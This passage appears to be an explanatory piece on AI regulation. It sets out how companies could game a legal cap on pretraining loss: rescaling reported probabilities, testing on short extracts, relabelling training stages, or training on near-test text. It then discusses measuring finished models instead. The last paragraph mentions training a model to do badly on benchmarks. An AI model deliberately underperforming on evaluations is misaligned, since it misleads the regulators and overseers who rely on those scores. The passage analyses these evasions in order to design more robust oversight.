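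One such version takes only a few lines of code. Before reporting the probabilities, a company could multiply them all by 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary. This adds about 0.105 (−ln 0.9) to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of about 0.865. The tokens keep the same ranking, so the most likely token never changes. An auditor would notice this from the software, but not from the published figure alone.

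Other methods would be harder to detect because they resemble normal engineering decisions. oaoage reports Kaplan's point that the training set-up and the evaluation format can both change the measured loss. A company could test its model on short extracts instead of whole files, which raises the loss because the model sees less of the preceding text. It could leave code that resembles the test set out of pretraining and teach it later. It could also stop pretraining early, record the loss, and count the rest of the training as post-training. To make the loss look low instead, it could train on text very similar to the test set.

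Fixed rules, such as a shared test text, a standard format and an agreed definition of a base model, could prevent some of this. They would not deal with a company that obeyed the limit honestly and put its effort elsewhere. Kaplan expects a cap on loss to push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. The limit itself would then make loss a worse guide to capability. He therefore proposes measuring finished models directly, using a general score such as the ECI alongside other tests. A company could manipulate that score too, for instance by training a model to do badly on the benchmarks, but if it did not, real capability gains from post-training would raise the score.
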